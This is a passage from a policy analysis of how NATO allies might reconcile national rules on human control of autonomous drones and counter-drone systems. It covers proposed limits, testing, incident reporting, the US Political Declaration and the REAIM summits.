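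National caveats are more flexible, since a government can write one for a single operation without negotiating a treaty. In Afghanistan, several allies restricted where their troops could go or what combat they could join, and commanders complained that this made planning difficult. Canada could attach a caveat to its data instead of its troops, forbidding any drone to use a Canadian detection to attack without a person's approval.

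In air defence, however, the pressure is to remove restrictions. Before the Ankara summit, natoaktual.cz, citing Politico, reported a proposal to let NATO's top commander order suspicious objects shot down without waiting for individual governments to consent.

### Oktenli's machine-readable thresholds

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, wants allies to settle these conflicts before they field a shared system. Each country would declare, in a form that software can read, what human approval it requires before a weapon attacks. The system would apply the most restrictive declaration and record which one it used. Allies would also rehearse disagreements in exercises. In the truck example, the software would apply Canada's declaration and hold the drone back until somebody approved the target.

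In Global Security Review, Oktenli adds that each declaration should explain how to recall an attack, and that a single tested procedure should be able to halt any coalition weapon, whichever country owns it.

The records and rehearsals would be useful even if the allies rejected the rest. The eight countries building the eastern network could use rehearsals to find conflicts between their rules before a real attack exposes them. Investigators would learn from the records which rule a drone had followed.

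Another weakness of the automatic default is that there may be no single strictest rule, because human control has several dimensions. Suppose one ally requires approval for each target but lets its drones roam a whole district. Another lets its drones choose their own targets, but only tanks, within one square kilometre and for five minutes. Software could combine the tightest settings from both, but the resulting weapon might not be useful to either army.

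The British and American standards would be particularly hard to encode because what is "appropriate" depends on a commander's judgement of the circumstances. Both governments would have to turn a flexible phrase into definite settings, which they have so far avoided doing. A setting that requires approval also cannot ensure that the approval is meaningful, since the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado would have complied with such a setting.

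Secrecy is another difficulty. Oktenli warns that an enemy could study the differences between allies' rules and design provocations that only some allies' weapons would respond to. Yet Oktenli also suggests that allies publish their national profiles. Sharing the detailed settings only within the alliance would be safer, although a patient enemy could still infer some of them from how the weapons behaved. An enemy that broke into the system could also disable every weapon on it by entering one extremely strict rule.

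### Seven possible limits

Allies would have fewer conflicts to resolve if they first agreed on a minimum set of limits. The table matches each possible limit with a NATO instrument. Rules of engagement apply to a particular operation, while a standardisation agreement sets a common requirement that each member can accept, accept with reservations or decline. No member appears to have responded to this exact list, so the last column is inferred from existing policies.

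| Limit | Possible NATO instrument | How to check compliance | Probable objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous attacks on people | Rules of engagement | Inspect target profiles and attack logs | United States, Finland, Poland, Baltic states |
| Listed military objects only | Targeting doctrine, with a list for each operation | Test the software on objects that are not listed | United States, Britain, some frontline states |
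| Bounds on area and time | Orders for each operation | Compare flight logs with the orders | Few on principle, more on particular numbers |
| Safe default when the link is lost | Standardisation agreement | Jam the drone in a trial | United States, Britain, some frontline states |
| Shared test standards | Standardisation agreement and the review board's certification standard | Run common tests at an independent range | United States, Türkiye |
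| Pooled weapons reviews | Voluntary arrangement between national legal advisers | Keep a review record for each software version | United States, Britain, France, Türkiye |
| Incident reports | NATO's lessons-learned centre in Lisbon | Compare reports with weapon logs | United States, and others worried about liability |

#### People and military objects

After the November conference in Geneva, the ICRC repeated its call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also supports such a ban.

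A ban would hardly limit NATO's ability to fight a column of tanks, but it would have more effect against infantry advancing on foot, as Russian soldiers often do in Ukraine. A drone that lost its link to its operator would not be allowed to attack them unless a person had already chosen them as targets.

The treaty banning anti-personnel landmines is a discouraging precedent. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left it, which any party can do with six months' notice. Having regained the right to lay mines, which nobody aims, they would be unlikely to give up drones that select their own targets. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty, so withdrawal was a choice. Still, the departures suggest that a ban will last only while the most exposed countries believe they can defend themselves without the weapon.

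To check this limit, inspectors would have to confirm that detecting a person can stop an attack but never start one. Looking for software that recognises people would not be enough, because a drone needs that software to call off an attack when a pedestrian appears.

The allies could agree on a list of objects that autonomous weapons may target, such as tanks, artillery, radars, warships and incoming drones. This would keep the allies close to what armed forces do now, although Sari (2026) expects AI to extend autonomous weapons to more kinds of targets and places.

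The truck in the example would not be on the list, so a person would have to approve the attack. Frontline states could fairly object that supply trucks are among the most useful targets for Ukrainian drones. But recognition software is most likely to confuse soldiers with civilians when the target is a truck, so excluding trucks is a main purpose of the list. Even tanks would need care, because Bulgaria, like Russia, still operates the Soviet-designed T-72.

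#### Area, time and lost links

Limits on area and time are probably the easiest to share, because the American directive already requires them and British policy can rely on them. The allies would argue about how tight the limits should be. A commander can predict much about what a drone will meet in ten minutes over one road, but not in six hours over a province. Commanders could set the limits for each operation, as they already do when they reserve airspace for particular aircraft or weapons. Flight logs would show whether a drone had stayed inside its area, unless a false satellite signal had caused errors in both its navigation and its log.

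When a drone loses its link, it can return, ditch somewhere harmless, finish an attack on a target that a person has chosen, or keep searching for targets to attack. A reasonable common rule would allow the first three and permit the fourth only against listed objects, within a small area and for a few minutes. The United States, Britain and some frontline states would probably resist a complete ban on the fourth, because Russia could then protect a column by jamming the drones' links. Oktenli's common halt procedure would not solve this problem, because a jammed drone may not receive the command.

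Allies could test this limit directly, which they cannot do with most promises about human control. They could jam a drone on a range and watch what it did.

#### Tests, reviews and incident reports

The February 2026 summit in Spain on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM (2026), recommended that governments link each system to "defined use cases" for which they have tested it. A NATO standard built on this idea might certify a drone to recognise tanks in open country but not trucks near a town. The allies could test different companies' products on the same footage, which the manufacturers would not have seen beforehand. They would have to contribute that footage themselves, but *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) notes that states face political barriers to sharing such sensitive data.

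The counter-drone marketplace NATO opened in November could be a good place to start, because its purpose is to speed up purchases. If the alliance required results from common tests before listing a product, several buyers could rely on them instead of repeating the tests. American officials might see the requirement as one of the "unnecessary barriers" that President Trump has ordered them to remove, and Turkish exporters might worry about delays.

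Pooling weapons reviews would save even more work, but no government can hand over the final decision. Each country has its own legal obligations, and neither the United States nor Türkiye has joined Additional Protocol I, which requires these reviews. Allies could still share test evidence and methods, as REAIM recommends where national security permits. Sharing would help smaller members with few specialists, but it could also spread a mistake if eight countries relied on the same flawed test of an interceptor.

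Incident reports would help allies find such mistakes. REAIM recommends them, along with records that let investigators trace what a system did. The cluster munitions treaty offers a more definite model. It requires parties to report every year by 30 April, and it lets any party ask another about its compliance and receive a reply within 28 days.

NATO could adopt the 28-day deadline for confidential questions about attacks that hit the wrong target. Washington would probably resist, because the Pentagon had not published its findings on the Minab school strike months after it happened. Reports of near misses might be easier to share because nobody has died, and the Senate committee's bill would already require the Pentagon to record such incidents.

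### The Political Declaration and REAIM

States can agree on codes of conduct or political statements about autonomous weapons without negotiating a treaty. Debates about these weapons can wrongly suggest that the only choice is whether to negotiate one, according to *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025). Two recent attempts show how far such agreements can go without being legally binding.

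The United States launched its Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy in February 2023. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces its ten measures with a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, helped to develop the declaration. Under the declaration, states should test systems rigorously within well-defined uses, assign senior officials to oversee the most consequential ones, and build in safeguards against failure, such as the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. They should also keep the development process open to audit, but only by their own defence personnel. The declaration is not legally binding and does not require a person to approve each target.

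The declaration quickly attracted support, and by March 2024, 54 states had endorsed it and were planning three working groups, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The endorsers relied on the American government to organise the work. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* reports that the process stopped when the administration changed in 2025.

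The Netherlands began REAIM in 2023 and other countries have hosted it since, so it has survived the loss of American interest. Its 2026 document makes many of the same points as the declaration but adds incident reports and the sharing of review methods. It also states that the right degree of human involvement depends partly on operators' training and fatigue, which matter greatly when one person is checking targets from 40 drones.

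Support has fallen, however. More than 60 countries endorsed the 2024 document, but only 40 had endorsed its successor three weeks after the Spanish summit, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026). The list of endorsers in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), published by Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has since grown to 45.

Twenty-four of those 45 are NATO members. The eight allies not among them are the United States, Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. Five of these eight are among the eight countries that will be the first to use the alliance's eastern counter-drone network, and the United States led planning for the wider initiative. The allies most likely to need common rules soon are therefore the least well represented among the 45.

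The allies that did not sign may still accept the declaration's content. Delegates said uncertainty about US-European relations had made some countries hesitate to sign, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, likewise argue that governments unsure of their standing with Washington find it hard to sign principles it might oppose. That could explain the caution of Poland and the Baltic states, which depend heavily on American protection, though Finland and Romania signed.

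In *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert wants middle powers to write a code of conduct and preserve it until the great powers see its value. European members and Canada could do this. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM could take over some of the training and advice that the American declaration was meant to provide. But as of February no host had come forward for a fourth REAIM summit, and a code without the United States would leave out the supplier of many of the alliance's weapons.

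Purchase contracts might avoid part of that problem. A European government could refuse to buy any drone, American or not, that failed a jamming trial or kept no record of its attacks. Manufacturers would have a commercial reason to meet the standard whether or not Washington endorsed it.
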